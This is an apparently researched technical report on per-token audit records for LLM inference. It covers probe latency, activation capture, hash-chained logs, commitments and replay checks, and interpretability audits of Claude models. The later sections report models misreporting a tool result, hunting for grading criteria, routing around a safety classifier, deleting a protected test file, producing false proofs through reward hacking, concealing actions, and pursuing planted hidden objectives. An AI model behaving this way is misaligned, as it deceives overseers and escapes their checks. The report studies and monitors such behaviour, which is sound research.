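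A probe can make the engine wait for its result, or it can work from a queue while generation continues. If the probe is slower than generation, the queue fills up. Khatri tested a probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took to generate a token, with a queue that held four activations. Discarding the oldest entries kept generation running normally but lost 529 of 1,008 activations. Making the engine wait kept all 1,008 but cut throughput by 53%.

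A per-token record needs a separate value for "not scored". Otherwise, a token whose activation was dropped would look the same as one the probe scored as harmless.

Stopping an answer takes time too. vLLM schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so it generates at least one more token after a probe triggers a stop, and possibly several under heavy load. Reflection AI's system keeps these extra tokens from the user by releasing each token only after its score arrives.

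This protection slows the system. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing the four GPUs that ran Beam, throughput fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a fifth GPU reduced the throughput loss to 0.6%, but the operator then had to pay for five GPUs instead of four, and throughput per GPU was about 20% lower than without the probe.

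Copying activations out of the GPU also takes time. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, a library that copies the chosen values to a reserved area of GPU memory, then moves them to ordinary memory in the background. With seven capture points per layer, it slowed the processing of stored batches by 0.4% to 6.8%, compared with 34% to 60% for PyTorch's standard capture functions. In live serving at moderate load, DMI-Lib's average overhead was about 6%.

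These tests used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the overhead could differ for a model the size of Beam. Khatri measured Undercurrent's overhead only for GPT-2 on a laptop processor, where it was too small to distinguish from normal variation, and makes no claim about GPUs.

DMI-Lib can also run out of capacity, because the connection between the GPU and ordinary memory is limited. Its operator can then either stop recording some requests or let the model slow down. In one test, recording fewer requests cut the overhead from 692% to 56%. For an audit, complete records of some answers may be more useful than partial records of all of them, but the operator has to log which requests were not recorded.

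### Why attention weights are harder to capture

Undercurrent captures the output of an attention block but not the attention weights, which can't be recovered from the output alone. Yu and colleagues list these weights as inaccessible when the engine uses fused attention, the fast code in most serving engines. An operator could therefore have working concept flags but no data for an attention summary.

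Fused attention saves time and memory by combining several steps into one and processing earlier tokens in blocks. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 0 and fall in different blocks. After the first block, the code holds a running total of e², or about 7.39, and a vector sum equal to the first token's value vector multiplied by 7.39. The second block adds e⁰, or 1, to the total and the second token's value vector to the vector sum. Dividing the vector sum by 8.39 gives the same output as weighting the two value vectors by 0.88 and 0.12, but the code never stores those weights.

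An operator who wants them has several options:

- **Use ordinary attention code.** Yu and colleagues did this to capture every weight for a 17-token prompt in a small model. In a stress test with 325 capture points, including the attention weights, the overhead was 575% to 726%. Much of this came from the amount of data, so a short list from a few heads should cost far less.
- **Modify the fused code.** It could save each head's final total and calculate the weights of selected tokens from that. Blum and colleagues' attack detector already captures a few weights live.
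- **Save the queries and keys.** Software could calculate the weights from them later. But Yu and colleagues found that capturing queries and keys slightly changed the model's output at the usual 16-bit precision, because it interrupted an optimised series of steps. Capturing the residual stream left the output identical in every bit.
- **Run the stored text again.** Slower code could produce the weights only for answers that someone wants to review. This is probably the cheapest option, but the weights would come from a new run and might differ slightly from the originals.

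The refund entry has one capture field, marked "live, from the original run". An affordable version would probably need separate fields for the probe scores and the attention summary, because only the scores are likely to come from the original run.

### Detecting changes to the record

A reviewer also needs to know that nobody has changed the stored values. A hash function turns data into a short code, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different code. In a hash chain, each entry includes the code of the entry before it. If someone changed the factuality score for "60" in entry 268 from 0.81 to 0.18, that entry's new code would not match the one stored in entry 269. Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail software recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first mismatch.

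An operator who controls the whole log could change an entry and then recalculate every code after it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that logs the actions of AI agents and prevents such tampering by regularly publishing a code for each batch of entries on a public blockchain. The system creates this code with a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one code, the root, remains. To check one entry out of 1,024, a reviewer needs only ten other codes from the tree instead of the whole log.

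In tests, the system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and every attempt to present two versions of the log. It added 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Logging each token of a 180-token answer as an event would add about 9 milliseconds and 92 kilobytes, so protecting the record from later changes takes little time and storage compared with storing activations.

The system encrypts each event's content separately and puts only hashes in the chain. An operator could therefore give an auditor the key to one disputed answer without revealing other customers' conversations.

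But a hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the operator wrote it. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system can't guarantee that entries are true if they were written after someone took control of the computer, or that every event reached the log. The system would also preserve an honest mistake, such as a score taken from another customer's row.

### Committing to internal values before a check

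To check whether a stored value came from the claimed model, an auditor has to compare it with a value the model can recompute. With a commitment, the operator publishes a hash of the stored value alongside the answer and reveals the value only if someone asks. If the operator changed the value after publishing the hash, the two would no longer match.

Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, applies this idea to activations to detect a company that advertises one model but answers with a cheaper one. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. At each token, the autoencoder picks out the 32 strongest features. The company hashes these features and their values into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. A verifier then chooses token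 positions at random, asks the company to reveal the features at those positions, and compares them with the patterns expected from the advertised model.

In Liu's tests on three models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters, the method rejected all 17 substitutes. It added at most 2.1% to the running time when the model processed 32 requests together, but 18.5% for a single request. The data sent with each request was 224 bytes.

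The commitment doesn't prove that the features came from the answer the user received. A company could answer with a cheaper model and run the advertised one just to produce the features. Liu argues that this would make little financial sense, since in one test it took 97% as long as honest service. That is a reasonable defence against a company trying to save money, but not against one trying to hide what happened in a particular conversation.

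### Replaying an answer

If the operator has kept the model and the text, a reviewer can rerun the computation. The results usually won't match the originals exactly, because computers round numbers and GPUs may add them in a different order each time. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

In the refund example, a tiny difference could change the next token from "60" to "30", and the rest of the answer would be different too. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with a replay in which the reference model calculates its own probabilities at each step but continues with the token from the original answer. In models that send each token to a few of many MLP blocks, called experts, the replay also uses the original choice of experts.

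During the original run, the operator saves the scores behind these choices and returns a commitment to them with the answer. Guo and colleagues estimate that this takes about 1 kilobyte per token even for the largest open models, far less than the residual stream would take. In their tests, saving and committing to the scores reduced throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%.

They then compare the original and replayed probabilities using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If a replay gave "60" a probability of 0.44 instead of 0.46 and "30" 0.43 instead of 0.41, and all other probabilities stayed the same, the distance would be 0.02. The table shows how often the distance was greater than 0.1.

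| Advertised model | Honest run | Run at lower precision | Smaller model used instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | Not tested |

Large differences are rare in honest runs, but a single answer often contains too few to reveal a small change to the model. With thresholds meant to avoid nearly all false accusations, the method detected 42% to 99% of answers from a smaller model but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those from a run at lower precision. But even at a detection rate of 1.3%, an auditor who checked 300 such answers would have about a 98% chance of detecting at least one.

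If the operator wants to keep the model secret, it has to prove that it carried out the replay correctly, and the proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the answer. Guo and colleagues therefore propose proving only a small random sample. Their method can show that an operator is probably running the advertised model in general, but it gives much weaker evidence about a single disputed answer.

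Neither Liu nor Guo and colleagues commit to probe scores, though an operator could do so in the same way. A reviewer with access to the model could then replay the conversation, rerun the probe and compare the scores. If the probe has a memory, as Reflection AI's does, the replay would have to start at the beginning of the conversation.

The reviewer should compare scores rather than flags. In Liu's measurements, features from honest runs with different number formats and GPU code differed by a median of 2.1%, and by 6.5% at the 95th percentile. A score of 0.701 could easily become 0.699 in a replay and lose its flag if the threshold is 0.70, even though nothing important had changed. A replay that gave 0.40 instead of 0.81 would need an explanation.

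### Why a model update requires new tests

A probe's weights fit the activations of one version of a model. If the developer retrains the model, the same concept may lie in a different direction, but the old probe will still produce a score for every token. Khatri warns that new model versions, prompt templates and subject areas can make a probe less accurate.

Probes sometimes still work after a model is updated. In Tsatsos's experiments, the AUCs of probes for unsafe prompts barely changed after developers had turned base models into chat models. But AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose an update adds 0.5 to every score before the sigmoid. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a harmless token that used to score 0.62 now scores about 0.73 and passes the threshold of 0.70, so the operator sees more false alarms.

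A change in traffic can have a similar effect even if the model stays the same. At the same threshold, the Iris Cyber Probe flagged 2.5% of harmless conversations in Reflection AI's synthetic data, 6.9% in data from real deployments and about 19% in a small set from an outside testing company. So an operator has to set the threshold using recent harmless traffic from its own service.

A retrained probe also needs new tests, because two probes with the same design and training examples can give different flags. Kramár and colleagues found that results varied substantially between random starting points, so they trained each design from 100 of them and kept the version that did best on validation data.

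Updates to the serving software can also change which vector the probe receives. Undercurrent supports only one minor version of vLLM at a time and checks the version when it runs. After an update, an operator can run a fixed set of texts through the old and new software and check that the activations match.

Ojewale and colleagues recommend linking every new model version to the reason for the change, an updated evaluation and an explicit approval. For a per-token record, that evaluation should include the probe's hit rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold in use. The operator also has to keep the old model, probes and software as long as someone might need to replay an old answer, because the new versions can't reproduce that answer's scores.

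## Audits that relied on internal signals

Developers have used internal signals to investigate large commercial models when they didn't know in advance what was wrong. These audits are detailed case studies, but they don't provide an error rate, because the investigators chose which cases to publish and rarely report how many similar signals did not lead to a finding.

### Translating activations into text

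Concept flags are limited to concepts that already have a probe. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from Anthropic that describes an activation in ordinary text, without a predefined list of concepts.

The method trains two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under audit. The first, called the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that lets the reconstructor get close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the remaining error. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

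FVE = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (mean squared distance from the average activation)

If the mean squared distance of activations from their average is 0.50 and the mean squared error of the reconstructions is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The versions for Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The reward doesn't depend on the text being true or even readable, and the two models could in principle develop a private code. The researchers therefore first trained both on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text before each activation. They later tested for a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

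Individual statements in the explanations are still often false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were right more often than those about names or quotations, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. These checks cover only statements about the input text, and statements about what the model was considering cannot be checked in the same way.

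### What the explanations suggested about Claude Opus 4.6

Because of these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the explanations mainly to form hypotheses, which they then tested by other means. The table shows three examples. The first two come from the audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, and the third is a small test they set up later.

| Behaviour | What the explanations suggested | Independent evidence |
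|---|---|---|
| An early version answered an English message in Russian | The model had represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it answered | Training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers |
| The model reported 491 after a rigged tool returned 492 | It had worked out 491 before it called the tool | An estimate of each feature's causal effect, in which the earlier answer outweighed the tool's result |
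| Asked for an odd number, the model gave an even one when its system prompt rewarded even numbers | It represented even numbers as rewarded | More odd answers after an intervention that replaced "reward" with "penalty" |

The first case has the strongest support because the faulty training data exists independently of any method for interpreting activations. The explanations also mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced that word with "champagne". The third case is weaker. The researchers edited the explanation, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector, and added that vector at one token of the prompt, but they could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public API.

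In the tool example, references to deception appeared at the token where the model wrote the misreported answer but not at the tokens before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded from this that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A single deception flag for the whole answer would have hidden where the references appeared.

They also used the explanations to look for evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. This happened in 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both of which were about designing evaluations. The rate of awareness was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model's own text never mentioned a test.

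The researchers could not observe what the model represented, so they checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. Steering towards evaluation awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on eleven evaluations.

The measure also missed awareness that was plain in the text. In one evaluation, the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, and the explanations indicated awareness less often than the model openly wrote about being tested. The 50 sampled tokens came from responses several thousand tokens long, so they usually missed the relevant passage. Even the explanations for tokens next to that passage gave no sign of awareness. An explanation that doesn't mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept was absent.

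### Finding a planted fault

A planted fault allows a fairer test, because the correct diagnosis is known. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that an earlier team had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 of these flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

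An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated this model with different sets of tools. The agent succeeded if it established that the model had learned that reward models have certain known flaws, and that the model's odd behaviours exploited them.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the verbalizer |
|---|---|
| None | The agent could find the root cause |
| Pretraining text only, including the invented study | No benefit, because searching the text already worked well |
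| All training data | Higher success rate |

Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any of these conditions. They revealed individual preferences, such as the one for chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. The verbalizer helped the agent identify the common cause but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours found.

The result comes from one fault in one model and depended on the layer used. Explanations from a verbalizer trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models, while those from a verbalizer trained on a layer just before the midpoint did. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights may already have contained information about the invented study. Some of its explanations could have come from that information rather than from the activation. This would be a problem for a reviewer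 who wanted to know what the model had represented at one token, but would matter little to an investigator looking for leads.

### Free text or a fixed list of flags

A fixed list of flags would probably have missed the cause of Opus 4.6's language switching, because nobody auditing the model would have thought to build a probe for "this user is really a Russian speaker". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that asking a model a direct question about an activation has a related weakness, because the question itself suggests an answer. A verbalizer that mentions Russian unprompted provides better evidence.

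A linear probe's flag has advantages over a verbalizer's explanation in a permanent record. Developers can measure the probe's hit rate and false-alarm rate for a stated concept, and the probe is too simple to invent details. A verbalizer is a full language model, so it could describe something it inferred that was not in the activation. Its explanations also vary between runs because it samples its words.

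The verbalizer and probes differ most clearly in how much computation they need. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 180-token refund answer would take about 90,000 tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to explain every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An operator could run probes on every token and use the verbalizer only for disputed answers, provided that the activations are stored or the answer can be replayed.

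### Flags and explanations in the Mythos Preview audit

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports using both kinds of signal on the same episodes. For large-scale monitoring, the company chose sparse-autoencoder features that matched a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. It sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a feature's highest value reached the 99th percentile of a comparison set. Software then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

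One flagged transcript showed the model searching the file system for grading criteria while a "strategic manipulation" feature was active. The system card describes a few such episodes "out of many more", but doesn't give the share of flags that were useful.

In another episode, which involved something close to a policy tension flag, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the block was right, then planned to leave the setting out and add a comment telling the user to supply it at launch. Features for policy violation, evasion and secrecy were active as the model wrote the comment, although it mentioned none of these in the text.

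The verbalizer's explanations from the moment of the block described the task as legitimate and included the phrase "deferring the flag to the user is the right call". Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the model getting around a check, but not a judgement that doing so was wrong. A reviewer who saw only the policy-violation flag could easily have inferred deliberate wrongdoing. For a later model, Claude Mythos 5, however, Anthropic reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them.

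The explanations and the autoencoder features sometimes disagreed about whether a signal was present. When Mythos Preview deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, the explanations referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, but no feature for awareness of grading was active. Anthropic trusted the explanations because they were persistent, and suspected that its autoencoder had never learned the feature. Anthropic did not test whether this awareness affected the model's behavior. A difference-of-means probe for evaluation awareness was noisy, and its scores correlated only weakly with judgements based on the verbalizer.

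A high score on even a reliable feature can precede either a risky action or a refusal. In one session, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Weakening this feature reduced the searching because the model used ordinary methods instead. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model more often refused to continue.

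### A tension between two emotion findings

The same system card reports scores for emotion vectors, which are directions derived from activations on stories about characters who feel a given emotion. Two of its analyses seem to conflict.

The first audit examined destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Anthropic cut real transcripts just before such an action and had the model continue them while steering its activations. Adding vectors for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did vectors for traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist". In transcripts without steering, destructive actions also tended to follow higher scores for positive emotions.

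In the second analysis, the model repeatedly failed to prove an inequality that could not be proved, and its "desperate" score rose as it tried. The score fell when the model settled for a trivial special case, and its "hopeful" and "satisfied" scores rose as it presented an incorrect final proof. In some other episodes, negative emotion scores rose before reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task properly.

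In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) argues that the system card does not resolve why negative emotion appears to protect against one kind of misbehaviour but precede another. The vectors may measure states that work like emotions and drive behaviour, or they may measure situations, such as running out of options or having a clear path to a goal, that people happen to describe in emotional language. On the second view, the "desperate" score falls once the model finds any way forward, legitimate or not.

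The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because different emotions could affect different behaviours. Peiris replies that this makes the emotional explanation hard to refute. The situational explanation is also hard to refute, since one can usually describe a fitting situation after the fact.

Peiris proposes a test that could help decide between these explanations. It would measure emotion scores in two episodes where earlier versions of Mythos Preview covered up something they had done. Anthropic reported autoencoder features and verbalizer explanations for these episodes, but no emotion scores. If the scores stayed flat while the concealment features were active, monitoring emotions would miss this kind of behaviour. If they rose and fell with those features, the emotional explanation would gain support. Computing autoencoder features for the reward-hacking episodes would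 show whether signs of the hack appeared before or after the rise in desperation.

Whichever explanation is right, an operator who watched only for desperation could miss destructive actions that follow positive-emotion scores. A falling desperation score would also be ambiguous, because the model might have solved the problem or found a way to cheat. A reviewer would need the text and at least one other signal to tell which.

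### Recording what the signals do not cover

A list of flags doesn't show how much of the model's activity it leaves out. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, cover that activity in a separate section of the audit. They train one sparse dictionary of 65,536 features, the atlas, on four open models. To audit a fifth model, they fit a linear map from the atlas features to that model's activations, then train a second dictionary on the part of the activations that the map doesn't reproduce.

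This remainder can be large. The atlas left 59% of the variance unexplained for Mistral-7B and 73% for Qwen2.5-7B. Another atlas, built from four models including Qwen, left 53% of Qwen's variance unexplained, so part of the 73% reflects how Qwen differs from the other models.

To test the method, Wu and Che trained both models to pursue hidden objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They compared transcripts that showed the objective with ordinary ones and ranked features by the difference in activation. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in the second dictionary in every run on both models. On Mistral, the corresponding feature ranked 12th on average in an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th in a dictionary shared with one other model.

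This comparison may favour the atlas, because its second dictionary was trained on transcripts about the objective, while the other two were trained on 400 million tokens. The ranking also requires prompts that bring out the behaviour, so an auditor would already need some idea of what to look for.

Wu and Che require an intervention only when an audit claims that a feature caused something in the target model. The same rule would suit a per-token record. When they subtracted the features' directions at every generated token, the share of answers showing the planted objectives fell from 100% to 59% at a strength of 14, 5% at 15 and 0% at 16. Changing only the prompt's activations had no effect, even at a strength of 64. These results support a causal claim, though the altered answers could become generic.

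Wu and Che describe the profile as "a coverage artifact rather than a classifier" when the atlas comes from models already vetted for safety. A feature outside the atlas deserves attention but is not necessarily unsafe, and a fault shared by all the reference models would look normal. Their report template has fields for the reference models, the prompts, the place where activations were captured and any unresolved doubts. In the refund entry, an equivalent field would list every concept tested, so a reviewer wouldn't mistake the absence of other flags for a clean result.

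### From investigations to production monitors

By December 2026, Anthropic had moved its interpretability team away from its long-standing goal of fully explaining how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is the growing need to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on people and computer systems.

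Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. But Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. An operator with less access and experience than Anthropic has little reason to rely on such signals alone.

### Whether the record helps human reviewers

No published study appears to have tested whether people review answers more accurately with a per-token audit record. In the audits above, the people who interpreted the signals were mostly the researchers who had built the tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues graded 186 explanations by hand to check an automated grader, which agreed with them 97% of the time. That check didn't measure whether the explanations improved anyone's judgement.

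A direct test would give reviewers the same answers, randomly assign some reviewers the record as well, and compare how many errors each group found. It would also have to measure misplaced trust. Suppose reviewers without the record accept 30 of 100 wrong answers. With it, they accept 10 of the 60 that are flagged and 24 of the 40 that aren't. The flags helped where they appeared, but the total rose to 34 because reviewers took a missing flag as reassurance. Testing highlighted words or attention maps separately wouldn't show whether the full record helps, since its reviewers have to weigh several signals that may conflict.
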